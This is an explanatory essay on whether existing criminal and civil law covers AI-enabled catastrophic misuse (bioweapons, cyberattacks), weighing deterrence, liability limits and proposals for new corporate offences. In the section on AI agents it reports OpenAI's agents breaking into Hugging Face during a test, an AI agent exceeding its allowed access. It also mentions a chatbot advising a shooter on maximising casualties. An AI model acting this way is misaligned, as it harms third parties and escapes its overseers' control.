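# Is existing law enough for AI-enabled catastrophic misuse, and what should trigger new rules?

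## What it would mean for existing law to be enough

Catastrophic misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause mass casualties or billions of dollars in damage. Debate centres on two forms, building biological weapons and launching very large cyberattacks. Both were crimes long before AI could help with either. Criminal law, civil lawsuits, controls on dangerous materials and a few new statutes on advanced AI already cover part of the danger. Policymakers disagree about whether these are enough or whether AI companies and their suppliers need further legal duties.

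The threshold for "catastrophic" is partly a drafting choice. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has pitched a bill to US lawmakers that would let the government block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). In *The Adolescence of Technology*, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes of biological attacks with casualties potentially in the millions. The difference in scale affects whether existing law is enough. Police and courts have dealt with attacks that killed fifty people, and a large company can pay a billion dollars, but this is not much guide to how the law would handle a deliberate pandemic.

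Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with other available tools and sources, such as search engines and textbooks. A model with extensive information about virology can therefore still give a virologist little uplift. Amodei estimated that by mid-2025 models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several areas relevant to bioweapons. Tripling the chance of success is much more alarming if it started at one in ten than if it started at one in a million, in which case success would still be very unlikely.

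A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Older capabilities remain after newer models take over that label. The newsletter Hyperdimensional noted in early 2024 that the French start-up Mistral had already matched GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, on benchmarks with an open model about a quarter of the size. A rule that covers only frontier models can therefore miss a model from the year before that is still dangerous.

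Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, distinguishes three ways the law can step in. The state can prevent an act, as when it fences a reservoir against polluters. It can punish the act whether or not harm follows, as when it fines a hotel that has no sprinklers but has never had a fire. Or it can make the owner pay after a fire. A rule before harm is a legal duty that applies whether or not anyone has been hurt, such as a licence, a test or a screening requirement. Liability after harm means punishment or damages once an injury or an offence has occurred. The two are not fully separate because, as Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) observe in *Mapping AI Policy*, the threat of a future lawsuit also changes what companies do today.

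### Four jobs, and what would defeat each

Shavell judges law by the benefit people get from their acts, minus the harm those acts do and the cost of enforcement. By that standard, existing law is enough if the lost benefits and added enforcement costs of any further rule would outweigh the expected harm it removed. Expected harm is the size of a possible harm multiplied by its probability, summed over the ways it could happen. The law can be enough even if some attacks succeed, just as few people conclude that murder law is wrong because murders still happen. To keep expected harm low, the law has to deter attackers, stop attacks before they succeed, give authorities information and compensate victims. Its ability to do each of these depends on a fact about the world that a more capable model could change.

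Deterrence works on people who weigh a punishment before they act. Curl and Rozenshtein, citing criminological research, put far more weight on the likelihood of punishment than on its severity. A longer sentence for bioterrorism adds little if attackers expect to escape or die. The threat of punishment has never deterred attackers whom no court can reach or people who do not care what happens to them. Society has lived with this because so few of them had the skill for mass killing. Amodei suggests that ability and motive may be negatively correlated, because a person able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose. A model that could guide an unskilled person through the work would break that correlation.

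Deterrence fails when AI gives dangerous abilities to people who do not fear punishment. Suppose, for illustration, that a thousand people want to commit mass murder and have no fear of punishment. If one in ten thousand such people has the skill, the expected number of capable attackers is 0.1. If AI raises that share to one in a hundred, the expected number rises to 10 with no change in the law.

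Authorities can also catch an attacker in preparation. Criminal law punishes attempts, which Shavell justifies on the ground that an attempt carries a large expected harm even when it fails. The law tends to leave the earliest steps alone, since the state cannot yet tell who is dangerous. Interception therefore works only if preparation takes time and leaves traces, and if there are few enough suspects for investigators to follow. It fails if many more people become able to attack, if an AI system replaces accomplices who might have talked, or if harm follows the plan immediately. Curl and Rozenshtein give a cyberattack on critical infrastructure as an example of a harm that leaves little time to respond. Investigators may have more time to stop a biological attack. Amodei expects that a novice with AI guidance would still need weeks or months, and the Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier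 of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* finds that the need for laboratories, equipment and trained people remains a real barrier, though a weakening one.

The third job, information, is easy to overlook because in ordinary lawsuits the victim usually supplies it. The victim of a car crash, for example, usually knows who hit them and has every reason to report it. Before a catastrophe there is no victim, and the people with knowledge are the developer, who tests the model and can see what users ask of it, and the companies that sell laboratory supplies. *AI fears hasten calls for regulation* (Gonzalez, 2026) reported that the public learned from Anthropic itself that "threat actors" had used its models to try to develop bioweapons. This job fails if capability grows beyond what the government can measure and those who know have no duty to tell. It fails more completely with an open-weight model, whose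 trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, because no company sees the requests of a user who runs it on their own machine.

But government ignorance is also a reason to wait. Where the state knows less about a danger than private parties do, Shavell's analysis favours liability after harm, because the harm itself is evidence of the danger. For example, if officials cannot judge how likely someone is to step on a live wire that has been left exposed, they do better to penalise the injury than to guess. This reasoning works for exposed wires, but it assumes that society can recover from the first harm.

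Compensation is meant to repair the victim's loss, which money cannot do for the dead, and to give companies a reason to take care. Shavell shows that this reason fails when a company's assets are small relative to the harm. Suppose an act brings someone a benefit of 50 and has a 10 percent chance of causing harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 100, which exceeds the benefit, so the act is undesirable. If the person pays only when harm occurs, they will refrain only if they have at least 500 to lose, since 10 percent of 500 is 50. A guaranteed penalty of 100 for the act itself will stop anyone with assets of at least 50.

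In general, liability deters a party only if its assets exceed the benefit of taking the risk divided by the probability of harm, and for rare catastrophes that threshold becomes enormous. Suppose a developer could save $10 million by dropping a safeguard (a measure that makes a model harder to misuse), but doing so would add a one-in-10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $100 million, yet the threat of damages would deter the developer only if it had more than $100 billion to lose, or twice that if victims had an even chance of failing in court. A fine of slightly more than $10 million would also deter it, if the developer were certain to pay.

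Amodei reports that the filters Anthropic uses to block bioweapon-related output account for close to 5 percent of the cost of running some of its models, and he worries that competitors will drop theirs to save money. A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would address this incentive through liability, by making frontier companies jointly responsible for catastrophic damages that exceed what one of them can pay.

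### Whether an act is illegal, and whether that prevents it

Much of the public argument confuses whether the law already forbids an act with whether forbidding the act prevents it. Releasing a pathogen to kill people is a grave crime with or without AI, but that does very little to settle whether existing law is enough.

Hyperdimensional argued against AI regulation on the grounds that anyone planning a biological attack is already outside the law and will not worry about a government fine. That is true, but it is equally true of criminal penalties. A duty on a developer works differently because it depends on the cooperation of the developer, which has offices, assets and a reputation, rather than that of the attacker. The newsletter's better argument is that open models and scientific datasets circulate freely, so a rule on compliant companies leaves the attacker other routes. It proposed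 controlling the physical steps instead, with mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and identity checks at automated laboratories. Those rules would also apply before any harm occurs, but to different businesses.

The confusion also makes it easy to miss important acts that no law clearly forbids. A seller might fill a DNA order without checking it, or a company might weaken a safeguard it adopted voluntarily. More money for police or prosecutors would not fix this, because the gap is in what the law covers.

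### Two positions on how long to wait

One camp would regulate harmful uses with existing law and add rules only on strong evidence. Its fullest statements come from Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups. *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* argues for regulating harm directly rather than indirectly through rules on development. The firm wants courts to presume that users are liable for what they prompted, unless the responsibility clearly lies with the developer, and it wants enforcement agencies to have the staff and expertise to bring cases. *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* would have those agencies map how current law applies to AI and recommend fixes for the gaps. New law would be based on marginal risk, the danger AI adds to what people could already do, which is close to uplift. *Base AI Policy on Evidence Not Existential Angst*,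 from December 2024, says regulators should not depart from the existing regime until they understand that added danger.

Others made similar arguments in the autumn of 2026. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's "AI czar", said that product liability, rather than an approval regime, should discipline AI companies (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) quotes him as saying of fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic." *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have* (Chisholm, 2026) takes a similar position. Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, urged light-touch legislation that could survive a presidential veto.

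Some academic work also supports this case. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue that general-purpose models are poor targets for regulation because the things a regulator can easily measure, such as a model's size or the computing power behind it, are a poor guide to the harm it might do in a given use. They would regulate uses and the whole chain of conditions that leads to a harm. LawAI, a legal research institute, has published a further argument that liability doesn't require prior agreement on how large a risk is, whereas officials who approve products must first decide which risks are acceptable.

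The other camp holds that some harms are so large that lawmakers should not wait for them to happen. "Even if this motive is extremely rare, it only has to materialize once," Amodei writes of the wish to kill as many people as possible. He would still start cautiously, with laws that require companies to disclose their safety practices, and add targeted rules as the risks become clearer, though he thinks the time for a law on bioweapons may be near. Anthropic's draft bill is also narrow. A spokesperson said that it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Rubenstein (2026), in *The Myth of Inevitability*, goes further and argues that states have a moral duty to protect their citizens if Congress does not act.

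Some members of this camp support liability but deny that it is enough on its own. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, wants AI companies to pay for the damage they cause but objects to treating that as a case against regulation. Contributors to Lawfare, a legal publication, give lawsuits a "subsidiary" role and would probably choose administrative regulation if they had to pick one. The European Union will use both, with strict product liability rules that start on 9 December 2026 and operate alongside the AI Act.

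Economic theory does not settle the argument. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, lists four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay, whether it would ever face a suit, and what each system costs to run. For catastrophic misuse, inability to pay and the chance of escaping suit both favour rules that apply before harm occurs. It is harder to say which approach knowledge and cost favour. A regulator can check whether a hotel has sprinklers far more easily than whether someone has left oily rags in a closet, and it is not obvious which of an AI company's precautions would be as easy to check as sprinklers.

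Both camps say they want policy to follow evidence, so they disagree less than their slogans suggest. a16z holds that AI creates no net new risk in cybersecurity because it strengthens defenders as well as attackers. Amodei sees some hope of that in cybersecurity but rejects it for biology, where a pathogen spreads by itself and a defence has to be organised. They also differ on how much weight to give human motives. Amodei concedes that the best objection to his view is that people who become able to attack may not want to, or may lack the patience for months of work, but he calls this "very flimsy protection". Finally, they differ on what should count as evidence. The absence of an AI-enabled mass-casualty attack so far is what we would expect if the risk were negligible, but also if it were a few percent a year and had begun only recently. Waiting for such an attack would mean acting only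 after a catastrophe, so a workable evidence standard has to draw on earlier signs, such as experiments, capability tests and failed attempts.

### Who is covered by what

US law reaches the people involved unevenly.

| Who | After an act or a harm | Before any harm | Where cover is thin |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Criminal law, including attempts; lawsuits by victims | Few duties specific to AI | People who fear no punishment or whom courts cannot reach |
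| Developer | Lawsuits, on theories that courts are still testing | State laws such as California's SB 53, which require safety frameworks and incident reports | Safeguards on frontier models are mostly voluntary (Belfer Center) |
| Supplier of materials | Criminal law and lawsuits | Controls on dangerous materials; DNA screening for federally funded research | No binding screening rule for all private DNA sellers (Belfer Center) |

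## What criminal law covers: attackers, helpers and AI developers

A crime normally requires a wrongful act and mens rea, the state of mind that makes the act criminal. Mens rea may be intent (wanting the result), knowledge (being aware of the relevant facts) or recklessness (consciously ignoring a serious risk). Someone who releases a pathogen to kill people has intent. The company whose model helped the attacker probably knew only that some user might one day do such a thing, which is why criminal law is much harder to apply to developers.

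The main federal offences are in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* title.

| Section | Act | State of mind | Maximum penalty | Does planning with a chatbot break it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 175(a) | Making, acquiring or possessing a biological agent, toxin or delivery system as a weapon | Knowledge, plus a non-peaceful purpose | Life | Only if further steps make it an attempt |
| 175(b) | Possessing an agent of a type or quantity that no peaceful purpose justifies | Knowledge | 10 years | No |
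| 175b | Possessing a listed agent while unregistered or barred | Knowledge, with no need for intent to harm | 5 years if unregistered, 10 if barred | No |
| 2332a | Using or threatening to use a weapon of mass destruction | None stated, though courts usually presume one | Death, if anyone dies | Only if further steps make it an attempt |
| 842(p) | Teaching how to make or use such a weapon | Intent that a violent federal crime follow, or knowledge that the learner intends one | 20 years | No, since it covers the teacher |
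| 2339A | Giving material support for listed crimes | Knowledge or intent that the support will serve the crime | 15 years, or life if anyone dies | Probably not, for someone acting alone |
| 1030(a)(5)(A) | Sending code or commands that damage a computer | Knowledge of the sending, intent to damage | Usually 10 years for a first offence, or life if the offender knowingly or recklessly causes death | Only if further steps make it an attempt |

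Biological offences apply earliest, allowing police to act before an attack and, in some cases, without proving that anyone planned one. Under section 175b of the U.S. Code, a person who keeps a listed pathogen without registering commits a crime even if they intend no harm. Congress added that section after the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to a U.S. House of Representatives report. Section 175c sets a minimum of 25 years in prison for knowingly making or possessing the smallpox virus or a close genetic derivative. But these offences apply to physical agents, so a person who only learns how to make a toxin does not commit one.

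Cyber law has no equivalent. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law* lists seven kinds of conduct that section 1030 prohibits, including computer fraud and unauthorised access to government machines. Writing or owning malicious code is not one of them. The definition of a weapon of mass destruction in section 2332a of the U.S. Code covers explosive, chemical, biological and radiological weapons. A cyberattack that killed thousands of people by shutting down hospitals would therefore not count as using a weapon of mass destruction, although it could carry a life sentence under section 1030. Section 842(p) uses the same definition, so it does not cover teaching someone to carry out that attack.

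Material support law fills part of this gap. Section 2339A of the U.S. Code applies to anyone who supplies services, training or "expert advice or assistance" for a long list of crimes, including the destruction of energy facilities and, through a cross-reference, the most damaging computer attacks. *Terrorist Material Support* (Doyle, 2023) ranks this law and its companion statute on support for designated foreign groups among the most frequently prosecuted federal anti-terrorism statutes.

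### Planning with a chatbot

A man who asks a chatbot how to grow a pathogen and where to release it, but does nothing else, has probably committed no federal crime. Federal courts generally require an attempt to include a substantial step towards the crime that strongly confirms the person's intent, and a conversation alone will rarely be enough. Ordering a pathogen or setting up equipment to grow it could be enough, and his messages would then be evidence of his intent.

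Conspiracy law applies much earlier, at the planning stage, but it requires an agreement between at least two people who intend to carry it out. A chatbot is not a person and cannot agree to anything in the legal sense. If the man had recruited a microbiologist, both could have been guilty of conspiracy before either touched a pathogen. If he gets the same help from a model, he has not conspired with anyone, and police lose that ground for an early arrest.

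British law intervenes sooner. The Terrorism Act 2006 makes it an offence, with a maximum sentence of life, to do anything in preparation for an act of terrorism. A planning session with a chatbot could qualify if prosecutors proved the intent. The Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect or view information likely to be useful to a terrorist without a reasonable excuse. The Biological Weapons Act 1974 resembles section 175.

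The preparation offence applies only if the attacker has a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. The man who murdered three girls in Southport in 2024 had made ricin and kept an al-Qaeda manual, but police found no such cause. The ricin and the manual came to light only after the killings, and he pleaded guilty to offences covering both. In 2025 Jonathan Hall, the government's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, recommended that Parliament create an offence of preparing a mass killing, whatever the motive.

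UK law also goes further than section 1030 on computer crime. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 forbids supplying a program that the supplier believes is likely to be used for hacking. It also allows a life sentence for the most serious unauthorised acts, including reckless ones.

### Why knowledge is usually not enough to convict a helper

Secondary liability is responsibility for helping with or joining in a wrong that someone else commits. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, explains that a person is liable for aiding a crime only if they take an active step to further it and want it to succeed, so knowing about the crime is not enough. Without this rule, a telephone company that knows some of its customers are drug dealers would be an accomplice to their deals.

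The Supreme Court applied similar reasoning in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). Relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub had sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for hosting the group's material. The Court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies had provided the same services to everyone, and aiding required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in the wrong. The case was civil, but the Court drew on criminal law, and it left room for liability where a company sells especially dangerous goods to a terrorist group. A court might have to decide whether a model that can design pathogens is more like a social network or those goods.

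The federal prosecution of Backpage, a classified advertising website, shows the kind of conduct that proves purpose. Many of the site's advertisements were for prostitution. Staff edited them to disguise what was being sold and taught advertisers how to get past the site's own moderators. They also capped the number of reports they sent to a child-protection centre. After the government seized the site in 2018, two company officers pleaded guilty and a jury convicted three more. The charges were for promoting prostitution rather than aiding it, but they required a similar intent.

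In 2014, prosecutors charged FedEx with shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies, alleging that it had continued despite repeated warnings from drug regulators and Congress. Prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial without giving a reason. The judge had asked to hear from two drug-enforcement agents who dealt with FedEx regularly and had never told it to stop. Just Security points out that FedEx treated the pharmacies like its other customers, whereas Backpage shaped its service around crime. That reading is sensible, but the dropped case sets no precedent, and a different judge might have let it go to a verdict.

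A general-purpose chatbot looks much more like FedEx. The Justice Department has also signalled restraint. In August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of its criminal division, said that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". He was speaking about cryptocurrency developers, and his remark states a policy that a later administration could drop.

Congress has, however, made it easier to convict people who help with some of the gravest crimes. Section 2339A requires only that the helper know *or* intend that the support will serve a listed crime. Chesney (2004) told the Senate that Congress passed it in 1994, after the first World Trade Center bombing, and that supporters of an earlier proposal had hoped to deter terrorists' sympathisers. The second half of section 842(p) of the U.S. Code likewise covers anyone who teaches weapon-making to someone they know intends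 to commit a violent federal crime.

These two provisions matter more for AI companies than the general law of aiding does. A developer who knows that one user in ten million may be a terrorist does not know that its help "is to be used" in an attack. But if its safety staff read the messages of a user who is plainly building a weapon, and a manager decides to keep the account open, the company would be much closer to committing both offences. The law is less clear if software flags the messages and no employee reads them, because a company normally counts as knowing something only if someone who works there knows it. Developers of open-weight models are the least likely to commit either offence, because they never see their users' requests.

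Florida is testing how far the general rule extends. In April 2026 its attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over a shooting at Florida State University a year earlier. The accused gunman had asked the chatbot which weapon to use and where and when he could cause the most casualties, according to Prothom Alo's *Can ChatGPT be charged in a murder?*. The investigation's legal theory is that anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime is as guilty as the perpetrator. Uthmeier said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder", according to his office's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026).

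Since ChatGPT is not a person, prosecutors need to identify someone at OpenAI who had the required state of mind, or mens rea. Ramsden and Loring (2026), two lawyers who reviewed the investigation, consider this the central difficulty. OpenAI denied any responsibility (Fortune, 2026). Florida sued the company on 1 June and later asked the court to halt its development work (WFSU News, 2026). In September, Attorney General Uthmeier also proposed a new law with criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots take part in crimes (Espy, 2026), which suggests that he is not confident in existing law.

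### Recklessness, and what a developer's own tests prove

A company can also commit a crime of its own if it recklessly causes a death. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford on this basis after three people died in a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto. They argued that executives knew about the design flaw and left it in to save money. The jury acquitted Ford in 1980. The case established that prosecutors could bring such a charge against a manufacturer, but the acquittal suggests that it is hard to win. When a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and charged the backup driver instead.

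In *People v. Knoller*, by contrast, a jury convicted a dog owner of second-degree murder after her dogs killed a neighbour. Marjorie Knoller kept two very large dogs in a San Francisco apartment building, and they had threatened or attacked people or other dogs about 30 times. Experts and neighbours had urged her to train and muzzle them, and she admitted that she could not control them. The California Supreme Court held in 2007 that the charge required "awareness of engaging in conduct that endangers the life of another", so a defendant need not know that death is likely, let alone want it.

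A developer's own test can supply that awareness. Before testing, a company knows only that AI models in general might help with weapons. If the test shows that novices can complete steps with the model that they fail without it, executives who read the result can no longer call the danger speculative. A prosecutor could also show a jury the companies' published safety frameworks, which already describe help with biological and chemical weapons as a threshold their systems are approaching (Slabe 2026, *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*).

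To prove recklessness, prosecutors must show awareness of the risk, and also that the risk was substantial and taking it was unjustified. A company that finds a dangerous ability and then adds strong safeguards has evidence that it took the risk seriously, while one that finds the same ability and removes a filter to save money looks more like Knoller. Just Security suggests that charges would probably need repeated, credible warnings of specific and imminent harm, followed by a decision not to adopt feasible safeguards. A laboratory test would rarely amount to such a warning, since it shows what a model can do, not that anyone is about to use it.

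Causation is another obstacle. Knoller's dogs killed the victim, but in catastrophic misuse a person chooses to kill. Courts often hold that someone else's deliberate crime breaks the causal link between an earlier careless act and the death. A test result cannot remove that obstacle, though it makes the crime easier to call foreseeable. It also does not show that the company wanted an attack or knew that a particular user planned one, so it adds little support to a charge of aiding.

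If test results can become evidence against a developer, a cautious lawyer may advise testing less. The doctrine of wilful blindness limits this incentive, because courts can treat someone who deliberately avoids learning a fact as if they knew it. But prosecutors would have to show that the company strongly suspected the danger and took steps to avoid confirming it, so a company that never looked very hard for dangers would be difficult to convict. A legal duty to test would remove this advantage of testing less.

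### When instructions are protected speech

The First Amendment limits Congress's power to punish people who spread dangerous knowledge. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state may punish the advocacy of lawbreaking only if it is aimed at causing imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. Hardly any technical instructions would meet that test. Someone following a weapon recipe, for example, may need months to build the weapon, so the crime would not be imminent.

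In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court held that *Brandenburg* protects abstract advocacy but not detailed instructions that a publisher intends criminals to use. Paladin had published *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers, and was sued by the families of three people murdered in 1993 by a man who had followed its advice. But Paladin had conceded that intent for the purposes of its summary judgment motion, and it settled before trial. The ruling therefore does little to settle whether *Brandenburg* protects a publisher who merely expects that some reader will be a criminal.

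Free-speech concerns also helped delay section 842(p), according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online*. In 1995 the Senate held a hearing on bomb instructions on the internet, but Congress did not pass the ban until 1999. The final text requires either intent or knowledge of a particular person's plan, which keeps it fairly close to *Rice*. It does not cover chemistry textbooks or virology journals. A broader ban on releasing information that someone might misuse would cover them, and courts would probably strike it down.

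Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's answers count as speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to treat such answers as protected speech at an early stage of a suit against the chatbot company Character.AI. If other courts agree, lawmakers will have more freedom to regulate what models produce than what people publish.

### When an AI agent acts and no human intended it

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. A user who orders an agent to attack a power grid cannot use the agent's independence as a defence, because federal law treats a person who wilfully causes a criminal act as though they had performed it themselves. The law has a gap when an agent commits a criminal act that no human wanted, as when OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. Slabe argues that a human who did the same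 would have committed a series of crimes, but that no offence clearly fits when software does it.

The wording of section 1030 of the U.S. Code supports this. It requires someone to access a computer intentionally or to send damaging code knowingly, and engineers who were running a test did neither. Even its offence of recklessly causing damage applies only to a person who first gained access intentionally. The usual way of convicting a company also fails, because an AI agent is neither an employee nor a manager. American law holds a company responsible for crimes its employees commit in the course of their work and for its benefit, while English law requires the offender to be a senior manager.

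Catastrophic misuse by definition involves a person who means harm, so the gap matters mainly for proof. An attacker could give an agent a vague hostile goal, let it choose the method, and later insist that they never told it to target a hospital. The more an agent decides for itself, the harder that claim is to disprove.

### The case for new corporate crimes

The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis would close the gap by treating an AI system's conduct as that of the company that controls and benefits from it. Slabe objects that the quality of a company's safeguards would then not affect its guilt, and that courts would still have to infer a state of mind from patterns of behaviour. Slabe instead proposes a new offence. Prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a set threshold and that the company had developed and deployed the system. The company would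 be convicted unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions against the system causing such harm or materially assisting it. Because the offence includes assistance, it would cover misuse by customers as well as accidents.

Slabe's proposal is modelled on a British offence from 2023, under which a large organisation is guilty if someone acting for it commits fraud for its benefit, unless it had reasonable prevention procedures. American law has precedents too. In *Dotterweich* (1943) and *Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld convictions of senior officers for violations they had not personally committed, and Congress has made it a crime for a bank to wilfully neglect its money-laundering controls. Slabe argues that damages only move money, while a conviction condemns the conduct and lets a court order an AI model's withdrawal or supervise a company's reforms. Florida's proposal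 also includes supervision, along with heavy fines and payments to victims, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*.

An obvious objection is that criminal punishment should require a guilty mind. Slabe himself describes the offence as negligence with the burden of proof reversed, and a jury that has just heard about thousands of deaths may find almost any precaution unreasonable. Fear of such a verdict could keep developers from releasing useful models. Companies also can't know which precautions count as reasonable until someone sets a standard. A regulator could set one before a disaster and enforce it directly.

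For catastrophic harm, the second part of this reply seems stronger to me than the first. Courts already convict companies of crimes of neglect, so the offence would not be a radical change. But it would apply only after the harm had happened, and a fine cannot take more than a company owns. It would probably help most after smaller incidents, where the company survives and a court can force it to change. Slabe expects few convictions and hopes mainly to change how the industry behaves.

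### One attack, three attackers

If someone used an AI model to help grow a pathogen and released it in an airport, the release would violate sections 175 and 2332a, whoever they were. But the threat of prosecution would affect some attackers very differently from others.

The threat of punishment is strongest for a lone user who hopes to return to normal life after an attack. His sentence could hardly be longer, so deterrence depends on his chance of being caught. If he uses a commercial chatbot, his account may tie him to the plan. If he runs an open-weight model on his own computer, investigators must rely on what he buys or tells other people. Possession offences help in that case because police who find a pathogen can arrest him without proving where he meant to release it.

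A foreign government might instead back the group. Section 175 applies abroad when an American commits the offence or is its victim, and section 832 of the U.S. Code punishes support for the weapons programme of a "foreign terrorist power" with up to 20 years in prison. Neither helps much if the government protects its agents. In 2020 the United States charged six Russian military intelligence officers over attacks that included NotPetya, one of the most costly cyberattacks on record, but Russia's constitution forbids the extradition of its citizens. Prosecution can still deter a supplier in the United States or a scientist who wants to travel abroad, but sanctions and military retaliation are the tools for deterring the government itself.

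An attacker who expects to die has no reason to fear any sentence, even the death penalty in section 2332a. Police can still stop him by arresting him for an attempt or for possessing the pathogen, if they find him in time. The threat of punishment can also deter the people he needs, such as a friend with laboratory training who would face life in prison under section 2339A if anyone died. If a model replaces the friend, the developer may be the only helper left to deter, and under current law it faces little risk of punishment unless it knew of his plan.

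## What civil liability covers: lawsuits, insurance and harms too large to pay for

A developer may have to pay damages even if prosecutors could never convict it. Most civil claims require no guilty mind, and the victim only has to show that the claim is more likely true than not. The attacker is liable too, but a person who releases a pathogen can rarely pay the damages, so victims would sue the company whose model helped him.

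Tort law is the part of civil law that deals with injuries, and in the United States it comes mainly from state courts. Negligence, or failure to take reasonable care, is the only kind of tort liability that currently clearly applies to AI developers, according to *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026).

### What a victim must prove

Suppose a man grows a pathogen with a chatbot's help and releases it, killing a woman he has never met. Her family sues the chatbot's developer for negligence. They must show that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it breached this duty, and that the breach caused her death.

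Duty is usually the easiest step to prove when someone has died. According to contributors to Lawfare, a company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, both when it stores a model and when it releases one. Judges can still rule that a type of business owes no duty if they think lawsuits would damage ordinary commerce too much. Car dealers, for example, do not have to check that their customers hold a driving licence.

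The duty of care is much narrower when victims lose only money. A cyberattack that froze payment systems for a week could cost billions of dollars without injuring anyone or damaging property, and most of the shops that lost sales would probably have no claim in negligence. Negligence law may therefore not cover some catastrophic misuse, however careless the developer was.

To prove breach, the family must show that a reasonable company would have done more. Courts roughly weigh what a precaution would have cost against the harm it was likely to prevent. The family might point to a skipped test, a missing filter or an account that staff left open after warnings. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), expects courts to require this kind of proof, which is harder to provide while the industry's safety norms are still emerging.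 Like a prosecutor, the family could also use the developer's own safety framework as evidence.

The family must then show that the attack would not have succeeded without the developer's carelessness. This is close to asking about uplift, and the claim fails if the man could have got the same help from textbooks. Suppose a model that lacked a reasonable safeguard doubled his chance of success, from 1 percent to 2 percent. Half of all successful attacks would then have succeeded anyway, so the family falls just short of showing that the model more likely than not made the difference. If the model tripled his chance, the probability is two in three and the family wins on this point. Amodei's estimate for mid-2025, a doubling or tripling in several relevant areas, includes both cases. Evidence about the particular attack, such as a chat log in which the model corrects a crucial mistake, could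 outweigh these statistics.

### When a crime comes between the model and the harm

Even then, the developer can argue, as it could in a criminal case, that the man's own crime breaks the chain of causation. In *AI Insight Forum*, a statement to the US Senate, Arnold (2023) warned that an attacker's changes to a model may also break the chain. But a crime generally does not break it if the defendant's conduct was careless because it created the risk of that crime. For example, a locksmith who leaves a client's keys on a café table cannot escape liability for a burglary by blaming the burglar.

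Courts have differed on whether victims of mass murder can sue companies whose products or services the killers used. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, victims sued the manufacturer of the fertiliser they said the bombers had used. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), a federal appeals court rejected the claim, partly because very few people could carry out the complicated process of making such a bomb. In 2003, a federal judge in New York allowed victims of the September 11 attacks to sue the airlines and Boeing, because passenger screening and cockpit doors were meant to prevent hijacking.

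The reasoning in the Oklahoma case is weaker if a chatbot can guide thousands of people through the work. A developer whose safety framework lists biological weapons as a danger would also struggle to call a biological attack unforeseeable. I expect a court would let a strong case of this kind reach a jury, but no developer or victim can be sure of that. Ramakrishnan considers it indefensible for developers to owe nothing for misuse, but leaves open how far their liability should go.

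### Product liability, Section 230 and open weights

The family could also bring a product liability claim, which would require proving that the model was a product, that it was defective and that the defect caused the death. To judge whether a design is defective, courts usually ask whether the company could feasibly have used a safer one, though some ask whether the product was as safe as consumers expect. A model that explains how to grow a pathogen has done what its user asked, so the defect would have to be a missing or weak safeguard.

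Ramakrishnan reports that no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product. Courts have also been reluctant to extend product liability to information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, and a federal appeals court held that the ideas in the book were not a product.

Developers may also invoke Section 230, a 1996 statute that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what someone else wrote. It is largely why social networks are rarely held liable for their users' posts. The statute probably does not protect a chatbot's developer, because the chatbot composes its own answers, and Arnold calls this the most sensible reading. Congress could remove the doubt, and a draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn would end Section 230, according to PYMNTS.

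Open weights make almost every step harder for the family. Without a company's logs, they may be unable to show which model the man used. If he removed the safeguards himself, the developer can argue that his changes broke the chain of causation. Product liability may not apply, because it generally covers commercial sales and many developers give their weights away. Negligence law covers a careless release, but the developer can reply that openness also helps defenders and safety researchers. If the developer is in China, the family may be unable to collect an American judgment.

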